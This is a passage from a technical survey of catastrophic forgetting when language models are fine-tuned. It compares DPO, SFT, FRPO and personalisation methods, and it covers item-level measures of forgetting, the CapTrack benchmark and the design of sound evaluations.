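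Chen and colleagues had also tried a smaller learning rate, for SFT on the model's own answers, and found that the model learned too little. Shenfeld and colleagues varied the settings for both methods and still found a gap. RL's advantage may therefore be partly that it works over a wider range of settings. The results of Joshi and colleagues show that a model can learn from outside answers without forgetting much, so on-policy training is not essential. They do not refute the role of divergence, because smaller steps probably also keep the model closer to where it started.

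### DPO and the Thomson models

Like supervised fine-tuning, DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, which may come from other models. It also uses a reference model, as RLHF does, and in theory has the same optimal solution, though training on a limited set of preference pairs may not reach it.

In DPO, the reference model slows training on a pair as the model learns to favor the preferred answer. The size of a training step on a pair is proportional to σ(−βΔ), where Δ is how much the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one have risen since the start. At first Δ is zero and the factor is 0.5. With β = 0.1, the factor falls to 0.01 once Δ reaches 46, which is a modest change per token when the two answers are several hundred tokens long. SFT has no such slowdown built in and keeps raising an example's probability until it approaches one. However, DPO's slowdown depends only on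 the two answers in the pair, so the model's other answers can still change.

DPO should therefore forget less than SFT in many cases, especially if the preference pairs come from the starting model. Neither of the 2025 comparisons tested this. SimPO, which resembles DPO, showed forgetting similar to SFT's, but it has no reference model, so its result doesn't show whether DPO would do the same.

The available evidence mostly agrees with the expectation. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes a model that learned new facts through further pre-training and then a variant of DPO. Almost nine-tenths of the drop in its average score on six general benchmarks came during the further pre-training, and the drop during DPO was within measurement error. Half of the DPO data was general preference data, which helped limit the drop by an unknown amount. The CapTrack benchmark compares instruction tuning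 with DPO across many more capabilities. In a large survey of post-trained models, however, forgetting was similar under SFT and RL.

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, August 2026) gives similar evidence from a developer. Thomson Reuters adapted Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, to legal, tax and journalistic work, updating all of its weights while trying to preserve its general abilities. The developers found that straightforward SFT could damage these abilities quickly, even with old data mixed in, and that DPO was much more robust. They therefore left out a separate SFT stage.

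This observation is valuable because the model is about 50 times the size of the largest one that Chen, Razin and colleagues compared. But the Thomson developers were building a product, and they did not compare SFT and DPO on the same data at matched performance. Their SFT may have failed because of its examples or its learning rate. Qwen3.5 had also been through instruction tuning and reasoning training, so it had more abilities to lose by imitating outside answers than a model fresh from pre-training.

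### Training a model to survive later tuning

All of these methods try to limit forgetting during the new training. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, tried to prepare the model beforehand, so that it would keep its abilities even if someone else later tuned it carelessly. Their method, Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO), changes the RL stage. Ordinary RL maximises the model's average reward. FRPO maximises the lowest average reward that any nearby model would get:

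max over π of [ min over Q of E r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with KL(Q ‖ π) ≤ ρ

Here Q stands for the model after some future tuning, the answers y come from Q, and ρ limits how far that tuning can move it. Trying every possible Q would be impossible, but the inner problem has an exact solution. The worst Q takes the current model's answers and gives more weight to those with low reward. With λ as an adjustable setting, this turns the reward part of the objective, for each prompt, into

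−λ log E[ exp(−r/λ) ]

where the answers now come from the current model. When λ is very large, this is just the average reward. When λ is small, bad answers count for much more than good ones.

Suppose one model always earns a reward of 0.7, and another earns 1 three times out of four and 0 otherwise. The second has the higher average reward, 0.75, so it scores higher under ordinary RL. With λ = 0.2, the FRPO score is 0.70 for the first model and about 0.27 for the second. The second model gives bad answers a quarter of the time, and a small change to the model from later training could make them common.

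In the clearest test, Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths with GRPO and with FRPO until both versions solved 73% of the problems on a standard test. They then fine-tuned both on 25,000 programming examples using LoRA. The GRPO version's maths score fell to 42.3%, while the FRPO version, with λ = 2, scored 64.5%. Both learned programming about equally well, scoring 62.5% and 62.4%, so FRPO had not simply made the model harder to change. The scores are averages over three runs, with a spread of about two points.

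The benefit depended on λ. The maths score was 44.5% at λ = 10 and 53.6% at λ = 0.5. The researchers give a formula for choosing λ from the spread of the rewards and the expected size of ρ, which gave a value near the best one.

They also taught a Mistral and a Qwen model to refuse harmful requests, using either FRPO or GRPO, and then fine-tuned them on general instructions or school maths. The FRPO versions kept refusing more often. For Mistral, this held across 48 combinations of training settings, including when the two versions had similar KL divergences from the model before fine-tuning. Two models can therefore diverge similarly during fine-tuning but forget different amounts, depending on how they were trained before.

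FRPO can help only a developer who controls the RL stage. Someone who starts from a finished model has to limit forgetting during further fine-tuning or repair it afterwards.

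## Personalised models: what tuning to one user's preferences costs

Personalisation usually starts from a model that has already learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Further training on one user's preferences could undo some of that. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, found this loss on two of three datasets and called it the "personalization tax". Cao, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *COPE*, personalised a chat model without any measurable loss, so the tax is not inevitable.

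### Reward models for individual users

Dong and colleagues tested reward models, which score answers but do not write them. Developers normally train one reward model on all users' comparisons of answers. Dong and colleagues also trained a separate model for each user, and they compared the two approaches on three datasets.

P-SOUPS simulates users with opposite preferences for expertise, informativeness and style. For example, one user might want a short answer for a beginner and another a detailed answer for an expert. Personal-LLM uses eight existing reward models in place of users. Only TL;DR uses the preferences of real people, five annotators who chose between two summaries of the same Reddit post.

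To measure the tax, the researchers took a reward model that already judged safety and reasoning well and fine-tuned it on each dataset. They tested it before and after on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. Random guessing would score 50%. The table shows these percentages and how often the model agreed with the users' own choices.

| Reward model | Agreement with users, before and after | Safety | Reasoning | Chat |
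|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | | 92 | 84 | 96 |
| P-SOUPS, individual | 51 → 66 | 82 | 77 | 76 |
| P-SOUPS, pooled | 51 → 49 | 70 | 58 | 65 |
| Personal-LLM, individual | 62 → 77 | 88 | 83 | 94 |
| Personal-LLM, pooled | 62 → 73 | 83 | 75 | 91 |
| TL;DR, individual | 65 → 65 | 93 | 84 | 97 |
| TL;DR, pooled | 65 → 63 | 87 | 83 | 95 |

The individual models lost ten points on safety and seven on reasoning with P-SOUPS, and four points on safety and one on reasoning with Personal-LLM. Dong and colleagues describe the decline on safety and reasoning as up to 20%, but the individual models' only drop that large was in their chat score with P-SOUPS.

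The pooled models lost more than the personalised ones on all three datasets, so the loss does not come from personalisation itself. In 98% of P-SOUPS comparisons, at least 30% of users disagreed with the majority, so the pooled data was full of contradictions. The pooled model agreed with users 49% of the time, no better than chance, and still lost 26 points on reasoning. Contradictory labels evidently change the weights even when the model can learn little from them.

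Tuning models to individual users on TL;DR caused no loss, which the researchers attribute to the users' similar tastes. The majority's choice matched each annotator's own choice at least 81% of the time, so a personal model had little to learn. Agreement with users stayed at 65%, which suggests that the training barely changed the model's preferences. TL;DR is therefore weak evidence that models can be personalised without loss, since personalisation brought no gain here.

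Agreement rose by 15 points on both P-SOUPS and Personal-LLM, but P-SOUPS caused much larger losses, so the amount learned doesn't fully explain the losses. The simulated users in Personal-LLM are themselves reward models, presumably trained on general human preferences. Their choices may therefore still favour safe and correct answers, which would help preserve what RewardBench tests.

None of these results shows that a personalised chat model reasons worse. "Reasoning" here means recognising the better of two answers, not working one out. A flawed reward model affects users only after someone trains a chat model on its scores, which Dong and colleagues did not do. Such a chat model might lose little if the training is short, or become less safe if the reward model overrates unsafe answers.

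Individual models did help users with unusual tastes. One simulated user in Personal-LLM agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The pooled reward model predicted this user's choices with 35% accuracy, and the individual one with 71%. But this takes a lot of data. When a new user supplied only 30 to 300 comparisons, fine-tuning a pooled model further lowered its accuracy from 74% to between 71% and 73%. A developer with so little data would risk the alignment tax without improving accuracy.

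### A chat model that kept its scores

Cao and colleagues personalised Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, for 256 users simulated by another language model. Each user made 51 requests and gave feedback on some of the answers, and training updated Qwen3-1.7B after every round.

Their method stores each user's preferences in an embedding of ten artificial tokens, about 20,000 numbers per user, placed before the prompt. All users share the model's weights. Supervised training fits the embedding to the user's written feedback while the weights stay frozen. Reinforcement learning then changes the weights so that the model makes better use of the embeddings. The reward is a personalisation score if the answer completes the task and zero if it doesn't, so matching a user's style can't make up for failing the task. A KL penalty also discourages large departures from the original model.

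When users gave feedback half the time, the model's score on new tasks rose from 2.36 to 4.69 out of 10. The table shows the model's scores on three of the general benchmarks before and after the 51 rounds.

| Benchmark | Before | After | Reported standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 60.12 | 59.93 | 0.40 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 68.69 | 69.37 | 1.28 |
| IFEval (obeying explicit instructions) | 65.43 | 67.47 | 2.05 |

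All the changes are within one standard deviation, so the test gives no evidence of forgetting or improvement. It covers only a few abilities and omits safety, where the individual reward models had lost ten points with P-SOUPS.

The two studies differ in too many ways to identify a single cause. COPE used a learning rate of one millionth for the shared weights, while the reward models were trained with LoRA at a rate 300 times higher. LoRA normally needs higher rates, so this ratio exaggerates the difference, but COPE's training was probably still gentler. Joshi and colleagues found that gentler settings could remove almost all the forgetting from SFT, so gentler training alone might explain much of the result.

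The training method also matters. COPE trained the shared weights on the model's own answers, which tends to keep a model close to its starting point, whereas the reward models learned from fixed pairs of answers. In one version of COPE, the supervised training could change the shared weights as well as the embeddings. The personalised score for that version was 4.18, down from 4.69. Cao and colleagues suspect that this training damaged general abilities, though they report no benchmark scores for that version.

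Finally, COPE used one set of weights for 256 people, and the embeddings held most of what was specific to each person. Its result is therefore good evidence that a shared model can learn to personalise without forgetting, but weaker evidence about fine-tuning a whole model for one user.

### Training one preference after another

A personalised model may need several rounds of preference training, either because the user's tastes change or because the developer trains it on them after general alignment. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) studied how a later round affects what the model learned in an earlier one. They used DPO with LoRA to train Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct on one preference and then another, and measured both preferences after each stage. They used general preference datasets, so applying the results to individual users is an inference.

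Their main measure is the reward margin. In the notation used above for DPO, it is

β ( log [π(y_w|x) / π(y_l|x)] − log [π₀(y_w|x) / π₀(y_l|x)] )

where π is the tuned model, π₀ is the original model and β is 0.3. A margin of zero means that tuning has not changed the odds between the two answers. A margin of 0.925 means that the log-odds have risen by 0.925/0.3, or about 3.1, which makes the odds of the preferred answer about 22 times higher.

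The next table gives the average margins for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Training order | Harmless, after stage 1 | Helpful, after stage 1 | Harmless, after stage 2 | Helpful, after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 0.925 | −0.508 | 0.707 | 0.283 |
| Helpfulness, then harmlessness | −0.362 | 0.731 | 0.609 | 0.228 |

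Training for helpfulness after harmlessness lowered the harmless margin from 0.925 to 0.707. Training in the reverse order lowered the helpful margin from 0.731 to 0.228, a loss of more than two-thirds. In both cases, the earlier preference remained stronger than in the original model, so the forgetting was partial.

The order matters because the two kinds of training interfere with each other unequally. Harmlessness training lowered the helpful margin by about 0.5 whether it came first or second. Helpfulness training lowered the harmless margin by less, 0.362 when it came first and 0.218 when second, possibly because harmlessness training makes a model more cautious in general, while helpfulness training has a weaker effect on how it handles dangerous requests.

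The final models differ less than these losses suggest. The helpful margin ended at 0.283 with harmlessness training first and 0.228 with helpfulness training first. Harmlessness training lowered this margin in both orders, but the drop counts as forgetting only when helpfulness came first. The final harmless margin was also slightly better with harmlessness training first, though differences this small could be chance in single runs.

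The researchers repeated the experiment on three other datasets. Their results suggest that one can predict forgetting by training the original model on only the new preference and measuring the effect on the old one. The table compares this effect with the change when the same training came second, after training on the old preference.

| Earlier preference | Later training | Side effect on the original model | Change as the second stage |
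|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness (HH-RLHF) | Helpfulness | −0.362 | −0.218 |
| Helpfulness (HH-RLHF) | Harmlessness | −0.508 | −0.503 |
| Verbosity | Coherence | −0.363 | −0.273 |
| Coherence | Verbosity | −0.005 | −0.205 |
| Harmlessness (PKU-SafeRLHF) | Helpfulness | +1.318 | +2.859 |
| Helpfulness (PKU-SafeRLHF) | Harmlessness | +0.761 | +0.608 |
| Instruction following | Honesty | +6.152 | +6.919 |
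| Honesty | Instruction following | +7.471 | +7.783 |

The direction matches in all eight cases, and the size is often close. Honesty and instruction following reinforce each other, which is an example of backward transfer. The two versions of helpfulness and harmlessness behave differently because their data differs, so a preference's name is a poor predictor of whether it will conflict with another.

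An average margin can also hide losses on individual pairs. On PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness training raised the average helpful margin from 0.622 to 1.230. But the model favoured the helpful answer more strongly than the original model did on 67.3% of pairs before this training, and on only 57.4% after it. Large gains on some pairs had outweighed losses on many others.

Bhandari and colleagues also checked whether the second stage directly reversed the first. They compared the directions in which each preference would push the LoRA weights and found angles between 88 and 91 degrees on every dataset. Direct opposition would give 180 degrees, so they take this as a sign that forgetting comes from indirect drift. This is weak evidence, because two unrelated directions in a space of 84 million trainable parameters are almost always close to a right angle.

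### Preferences in the prompt

Many assistants personalise their answers without training, by adding a user's profile or past conversations to the prompt. This can also lower accuracy. *PREFDISCO* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on ten benchmarks. Average accuracy was 65.2% with only the problem in the prompt, 61.8% when the prompt also listed the user's preferences, and 60.1% when the model had to ask about them first.

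Li and colleagues did not train any weights, so none of this loss is forgetting. The task vector, the difference between the weights before and after, is zero, so neither weight averaging nor layer scaling can recover the lost points.

The effect varied between tasks. Accuracy fell by 12.1% on AIME, a set of competition maths problems, but rose by 5.4% on CommonsenseQA. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning on maths problems has made models rely on a few ways of solving them, which fail when a user's preferences require another approach. They did not test this explanation. They used models released up to 2025, and newer ones may perform better.

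As well as reducing accuracy, personalisation can make models more sycophantic, meaning that they agree too readily with the user's opinions. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that user profiles and retrieved memories worsened sycophancy by an average of 61.7% across 13 models.

One can separate such effects from forgetting by testing both the old and the new weights with and without the user's profile. A loss that remains without the profile comes from the weights, and one that appears only with the profile is an effect of the prompt. Cao and colleagues don't state whether they attached a user's embedding when they tested COPE on benchmarks. If they did not, their results measure damage to the shared weights but miss any further effect of the embedding.

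Training a model to handle user profiles better can itself cause forgetting. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *DRIFTLENS* that irrelevant facts about a user changed how models reasoned about open-ended questions, and they used DPO and GRPO to reduce this effect. The best DPO version of Qwen3-4B lowered their measure of the effect from 0.242 to 0.204 and slightly improved the model's maths and knowledge scores, but its strict IFEval score fell from 52.9% to 46.8%. One GRPO version of Phi-4-mini lost 4.2 points on GSM8K. Both methods change the weights, so weight editing could in principle reduce these losses.

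### When personalisation causes forgetting

Developers can avoid permanent damage to a model by storing each user's preferences separately. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (2026) describes a design that gives each user a LoRA adapter and leaves the shared weights unchanged. Switching off the adapter restores the original model exactly, but performance on old tasks can still drop while it is on. The adapters also captured a user's style, but the output included made-up facts about the user, stated confidently. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) uses a similar design and describes its protection against damage as limited.

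Using the same LoRA addition for every update offers less protection, because later training can overwrite earlier training. Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026), in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, trained three models of about a billion parameters or fewer in this way, on finance, science and maths tasks in turn. Each task had 500 examples, but the maths task consistently increased the KL divergence from the original model the most. The tasks did not involve personal preferences, but the result shows that training on the same number of examples can change a model by quite different amounts.

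Personalisation is most likely to erode earlier abilities when it makes large changes to shared weights and the new preferences conflict with what the model learned before. The losses on P-SOUPS and HH-RLHF fit this pattern. Forgetting is less likely when the preferences are compatible, or when training makes only small changes to the shared weights and stores most personal information elsewhere, as in COPE. A developer can check for conflicts in advance by training a copy of the model on the new preference and testing whether it still follows the old ones.

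If tuning has already changed the weights and caused a real loss of capability, the developer can still try scaling back the task vector, or blending models tuned to different preferences, as rewarded soups do. None of the experiments on personalised models described here tested how much of the personalisation would remain after such scaling.

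## Measuring forgetting item by item and across many capabilities

Studies of forgetting usually report the change in a model's average benchmark score. That average can stay almost the same while many answers change, because newly right answers offset newly wrong ones. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues tracked individual questions instead. Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy on liberal arts subjects such as history and law fell by only about one percentage point after instruction tuning. But 6.6% of its answers went from right to wrong and 5.7% from wrong to right, even after a correction for lucky guesses.

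The researchers argue that gains on some items should not offset losses on others, since learning about one US president does not make up for forgetting another. A lawyer who relies on a model for one kind of question benefits little if the next version fails on those questions but improves on others.

### Newly wrong and newly right answers

Harmon and colleagues define forgetting, F, as the share of all questions that a model answered correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards. Backward transfer, BT, is the share that went the other way. Suppose that a model's accuracy on a test with four options per question falls from 80% to 78%:

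| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 72% | 8% | 80% |
| Wrong before | 6% | 14% | 20% |
| Total | 78% | 22% | 100% |

Here F is 8% and BT is 6%. The change in average accuracy is BT − F, or −2 points. An F of 20% and a BT of 18% would give the same change, although the model would have changed far more.

Some of these changes are luck. A model that guesses may pick the right option one day and a wrong one the next without having learned or forgotten anything. To estimate how often this happens, the researchers assume that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among the k options. With four options, a guessing model is wrong three times for every time it is right, so its lucky guesses amount to a third of its wrong answers. In general, lucky guesses make up (1 − a)/(k − 1) of all answers, where a is the accuracy. The estimated share of answers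 that go from right to wrong by chance is then

F_chance = ((1 − a_pre)/(k − 1)) · (1 − a_post)

The first factor is the share of lucky guesses before training, and the second is the share of wrong answers afterwards. In the example, their product is (0.20/3) × 0.22, or about 1.5%. The formula for chance gains gives the same value. Subtracting it leaves about 6.5% forgotten and 4.5% gained, a net drop of two points. The researchers set negative results to zero.

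Their example does not seem to follow from this formula. They say that when accuracy drops from 80% to 70% on a four-option test, raw forgetting is 10% and corrected forgetting is "only about 6%". The formula gives a chance share of (0.20/3) × 0.30, or 2%, which leaves 8%. The version published at ICLR 2026 still has the 6% figure.

The correction may also be too small. It multiplies the lucky guesses by the model's overall error rate, which is too low for these questions because the model probably still doesn't know the answers, and with four options a new guess is wrong 75% of the time. For example, an unchanged model that scores 80% and guesses afresh each time gets 6.7% of the questions right by luck. On a second test it gets three-quarters of these wrong, or 5% of all questions. The formula subtracts only 1.3% (20% of 6.7%), so the model appears to have forgotten 3.7% of the questions.

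Two results suggest that the error is smaller in practice. First, the researchers tried a stricter measure, which counts an answer as forgotten only if it was right in both of two test runs before training and wrong in both of two runs afterwards. Across the benchmarks, this measure correlated closely with the corrected one. Second, they tested Intellect-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that further reinforcement learning had apparently left almost unchanged. Its corrected figures were 1.3% forgotten and 1.4% gained. Real models probably repeat many of their wrong answers instead of guessing anew each time, which makes the results less noisy. Results for smaller models may still be noisier because those models know less.

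A model can forget only the answers it could give without guessing before fine-tuning. Under the same assumptions, maximum forgetting is (k · a_pre − 1)/(k − 1), which is 73.3% for a model with 80% accuracy before fine-tuning and four options per question. A loss of 10% is therefore more serious for a model that could answer only 30% of the questions without guessing than for one that could answer 75%.

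### Forgetting by stage, size and subject

Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 tuned models with their starting checkpoints on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, which they divided into about 100 subjects, and on six sets of open-ended maths problems. They ran every test at least three times with different random seeds. They call forgetting low if it is below 10%, moderate if it is between 10% and 20%, and high if it is above 20%. The table shows the overall corrected figures for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

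| Training | Model | Forgotten | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further pre-training on code | Qwen 2.5 Coder | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| Further pre-training on maths | Qwen 2.5 Math | 12.9% | 6.3% |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen 2.5 Instruct | 8.2% | 11.0% |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 Instruct | 10.8% | 11.4% |
| Reasoning training from a pre-trained model | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama | 9.3% | 15.4% |
| Reasoning training with little data | s1.1 | 7.7% | 9.1% |
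| Reasoning training with much data, mixed subjects | OpenThinker3 | 8.4% | 9.7% |
| Reasoning training with much data, code only | Nemotron Code Reasoning | 17.7% | 6.7% |
| Reasoning training with much data, maths only | OpenMath2 | 28.8% | 4.2% |

Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting and somewhat larger gains. The forgetting was much milder than in many continual learning experiments, perhaps because developers adjust a model's training to avoid obvious damage before releasing it. Training on a single subject caused the worst losses. In OpenMath2, forgetting reached 28.8% of the questions, out of a possible 54.5%.

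The gains from instruction tuning are partly due to differences in how the models were prompted. Pre-trained models received a few solved examples, while tuned models received an instruction to reason step by step. On MMLU, the largest set of questions, the pre-trained models' examples contained no reasoning. The tuned Qwen 2.5 7B gained 19% on multiple-choice maths, where working through the steps helps most. The researchers attribute much of the gain to tuned models being easier to prompt.

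Larger models usually forgot less. With instruction tuning, forgetting in Qwen 2.5 fell from 8.5% at 3 billion parameters to 6.7% at 32 billion. For s1.1, it fell from 7.7% at 7 billion to 3.9% at 32 billion. The researchers report the same trend for further pre-training on code, but it is hard to see in the results, which were 6.8%, 7.6%, 8.0% and 6.4% from the smallest model to the largest.

Instruction tuning caused the most forgetting in the subjects labelled "culture" and "knowledge". For Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were 25.3% and 20.6%, compared with only 5.9% for science and technology. These figures are weak evidence that tuning damages cultural knowledge in general, because the two labels are broader than the tests behind them. "Culture" consists of just two tasks, one on the plausibility of statements about sport and one on film recommendations, and "knowledge" includes a task on counting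 objects.

SFT and reinforcement learning led to similar amounts of forgetting. The closest comparison is between QwQ-32B, trained with reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, trained with SFT on a larger model's answers. Both started from the same pre-trained Qwen model. QwQ forgot 5.4% and gained 10.3%, while the DeepSeek model forgot 6.0% and gained 10.0%. Their training data differed, so this result does not contradict *RL's Razor*, which compared the methods on the same task. But it suggests that the choice of method matters less in finished models than in those experiments.

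The data seemed to matter more. Models trained on a mixture of subjects generally forgot less than those trained on only code or maths, and models trained on little data changed little in either direction. With large datasets, the amount of data alone did not predict forgetting. Because the survey compared existing models that differ in several ways, it cannot show which difference caused the result. Blending some tuned models with their starting checkpoints did not reliably reduce forgetting.

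### CapTrack: abilities, defaults and execution

Counting changed answers works only for questions with a right answer. Tuning can also make a model refuse more requests, write shorter replies or lose track of a conversation. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, therefore define forgetting more broadly, as any systematic change that harms a model's abilities, default behaviour or reliability. They divide what they measure into three groups:

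- CAN covers what a model can do with an ideal prompt, such as recalling facts, reasoning, and keeping its accuracy when a question is reworded or in another language.
- WILL covers what it does by default, including whether it answers at all, how much of the relevant information it gives, and how long its replies are.
- HOW covers how reliably it carries out a task, for instance whether it obeys formatting instructions, uses tools correctly and remembers commitments from earlier in a conversation.

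The tests draw about 19,300 items from 28 existing benchmarks. Another language model scores 14 of the 52 measures. When the researchers compared ten models as scorers, their results typically differed by about one percentage point.

A narrow test can miss a large loss in other capabilities. In one CapTrack example, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model was trained on legal data. It then scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, and 0.7% higher on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but its multilingual score fell by 16.4%. All CapTrack figures are relative changes, so a fall from 50 to 45 points counts as 10%. They are not comparable with the shares of forgotten questions above.

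Thede and colleagues trained seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on legal or medical data mixed with general data. All seven had already been instruction-tuned, so the study measures the effect of further training on finished assistants. The researchers compared DPO with SFT on instructions and example answers, which they call instruction fine-tuning.

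In the main experiments, SFT and DPO used different data, and SFT's learning rate was five times DPO's. The researchers therefore ran a controlled comparison with the same number of examples, mix of subjects, learning rate and batch size. SFT lowered the average score by 12.66% and DPO by only 2.71%. DPO had lowered it by 2.43% in the main experiments, so matching the conditions made little difference to DPO's result.

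This is the most direct evidence so far that DPO causes less forgetting than SFT, as expected from its use of a reference model. But the comparison matched the training settings, not how much the models learned. If the models also learned less about law or medicine from DPO, part of its advantage may come from changing them less overall. A comparison at equal performance on the new task would settle this. Even under matched conditions, the two methods also need different kinds of data.

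In the main experiments on legal data, Llama's reasoning score fell by 8.2% after SFT and 1.2% after DPO. Among the CAN abilities, multilingual performance fell the most, a loss that English benchmarks would have missed. It dropped by up to 29.4% for Llama after SFT. For DPO, the researchers report a typical loss of roughly 9% but don't name the model family.

SFT changed default behaviour even more, though the effect depended heavily on the model family:

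| Change after SFT on legal data | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of replies | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Use of formatting such as bullet points and tables | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |
| Coverage of relevant information | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Obeying instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |

Shorter replies with fewer bullet points are not necessarily worse, and some users would prefer them. The models probably picked up this style from the example answers. The drop in coverage is more clearly a problem, because the replies left out relevant information. SFT also made some models refuse tasks with incomplete instructions much more often. Gemma's score for attempting such tasks fell by 54.9% and Llama's by 17.5%.

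DPO had smaller side effects, but it lowered Llama's score for refusing unsafe requests by 7.1%. The researchers also tried GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on the medium-sized models. It caused similar forgetting to DPO on average, although some models lost more reliability in carrying out tasks.

Unlike the larger survey, CapTrack found that model size had no consistent effect on forgetting and that broader training data did not reliably reduce it. Replacing the legal mixture with Tulu 3, a general dataset, reduced the loss of some abilities and increased the loss of others. Half of the legal SFT data was already general, so this contrast was smaller than the one between OpenThinker3 and a model trained only on code. General data may help most when the alternative is very narrow.

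### Knowledge that a test fails to bring out

SFT reduced Llama's instruction-following performance by 13.5%. After DPO followed SFT, performance was 1.7% below its original level. The preference data may have retrained some of this ability, but such a quick recovery suggests that SFT had not erased it from the weights.

*Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2024) attributes forgetting to a change in how a model infers from the prompt which task to perform. On this account, fine-tuning skews the inference towards the tasks in the new data but leaves the older abilities in place. A model trained heavily on code may then treat an ordinary question as a request for a program.

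Harmon and colleagues found that coding models given ordinary chat prompts without examples often answered a factual question and then continued with code, or put the answer inside the code. The tests showed large losses, most of which disappeared when the prompt included a few solved examples. Some models with reasoning training replied with a number instead of the letter of an option. Using another language model to find the answers, instead of a simple text-matching rule, reduced the most extreme result, for Qwen 2.5 Math Instruct, but left the overall pattern unchanged. Format errors therefore explain some of the forgetting in the survey, but probably not most of it.

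*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026), from a company that trains models to reason in Greek, provides the clearest case of an apparent loss. The company fine-tuned several models, and accuracy on commonsense questions fell by three points in all 12 versions compared, which looked like ordinary catastrophic forgetting. But when they asked the same questions in a format that restricted how the model could answer, accuracy was 1.7 points higher than before fine-tuning. Repeating the experiment 12 times had not exposed the error because it affected every version.

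Their maths results show how such a loss arises. Each prompt asked for the answer on a final line in a fixed form, and the fine-tuned models often left this line out. The table compares the original Qwen3.6 model with the released Greek version, first on all questions and then only on those where the model wrote that line.

| | Original | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, all questions | 92.9% | 83.3% |
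| Maths, answers with the requested line | 96.0% | 95.8% |
| Commonsense, all questions | 82.4% | 75.8% |
| Commonsense, answers with the requested line | 82.8% | 78.8% |

Almost all the loss in maths disappears, as does part of the loss on commonsense questions. This comparison somewhat favours the fine-tuned model, because the model may omit the line mostly on hard questions, which are then not counted against it.

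Wrong formatting was probably not the main reason for the accuracy loss in another model they tested, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. After fine-tuning, its accuracy on commonsense questions had fallen from 63.2% to 53.7%, and it omitted the answer line on 83.5% of them. Further training on the format cut the omissions to 25.7%, but accuracy barely changed, at 53.3%.

If tuning makes a model write a Python program when users ask for a letter, the model has become worse for them, even if it has kept all its knowledge. The distinction between a format failure and a lost ability matters mainly for choosing a remedy. A better prompt may be enough to bring out an ability that is still in the weights, but restoring a lost ability requires new training or a change to the weights.

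### What a sound test of forgetting needs

A sound test compares the tuned model with the checkpoint from which that stage of training started, using the same questions for both, and counts newly wrong and newly right answers separately. Testing the starting checkpoint twice shows how many answers change without any training, which is a more direct baseline than a formula that estimates the effect of guessing.

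The same counts show whether a drop in the average could be due to chance. On a test of 1,000 questions, the earlier example has 80 newly wrong answers and 60 newly right ones. The drop is 20 questions, or 2 points, with a standard error of about √(80 + 60) ≈ 12 questions, or 1.2 points. This is weak evidence that the model got worse on average, even though 140 of its answers changed.

Repeated tests of one trained model do not measure how much scores vary between training runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained a Qwen model three times, changing only the random seed. The scores were 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a range of 7.7 points, which was larger than any effect they had measured from changing the data or method. From this spread, they calculate that reliably detecting a 3.2-point difference would take about 40 training runs per method. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread,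 and other models may vary less. Even so, a loss of two or three points in a single run is weak evidence about the training method.

The test also has to cover more than the abilities closest to the training data, because performance in other languages, handling of long conversations, refusals and reply length can all change while knowledge scores stay level. Researchers should compare two training methods at equal performance on the new task.

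Before attributing a loss to forgotten knowledge, researchers should ask the questions again with solved examples in the prompt and a more restricted answer format, and manually check some of the answers marked wrong. They should report the share of answers in the wrong format separately. A loss that remains after these checks and recurs across training runs is a much better candidate for repair by editing the weights.

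## OpenLLaMA-3B: averaging the weights from before and after RLHF

Lin and colleagues tested whether averaging OpenLLaMA-3B's weights from before and after RLHF could recover abilities the model lost during RLHF. Averaging gave a better trade-off between reward and forgetting than almost every other remedy they tried. They also found that restoring the shallow layers worked best, so they developed Heterogeneous Model Averaging (HMA), which uses a separate averaging ratio for each group of layers.

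### The tuning run and what it cost

Lin and colleagues started with OpenLLaMA-3B after SFT on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT. They then tuned it for helpfulness and harmlessness on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, mainly with rejection-sampling fine-tuning. In each of ten rounds, the latest version of the model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model scored them, and the model trained on the best answer to each prompt. They repeated parts of the study with PPO and DPO.

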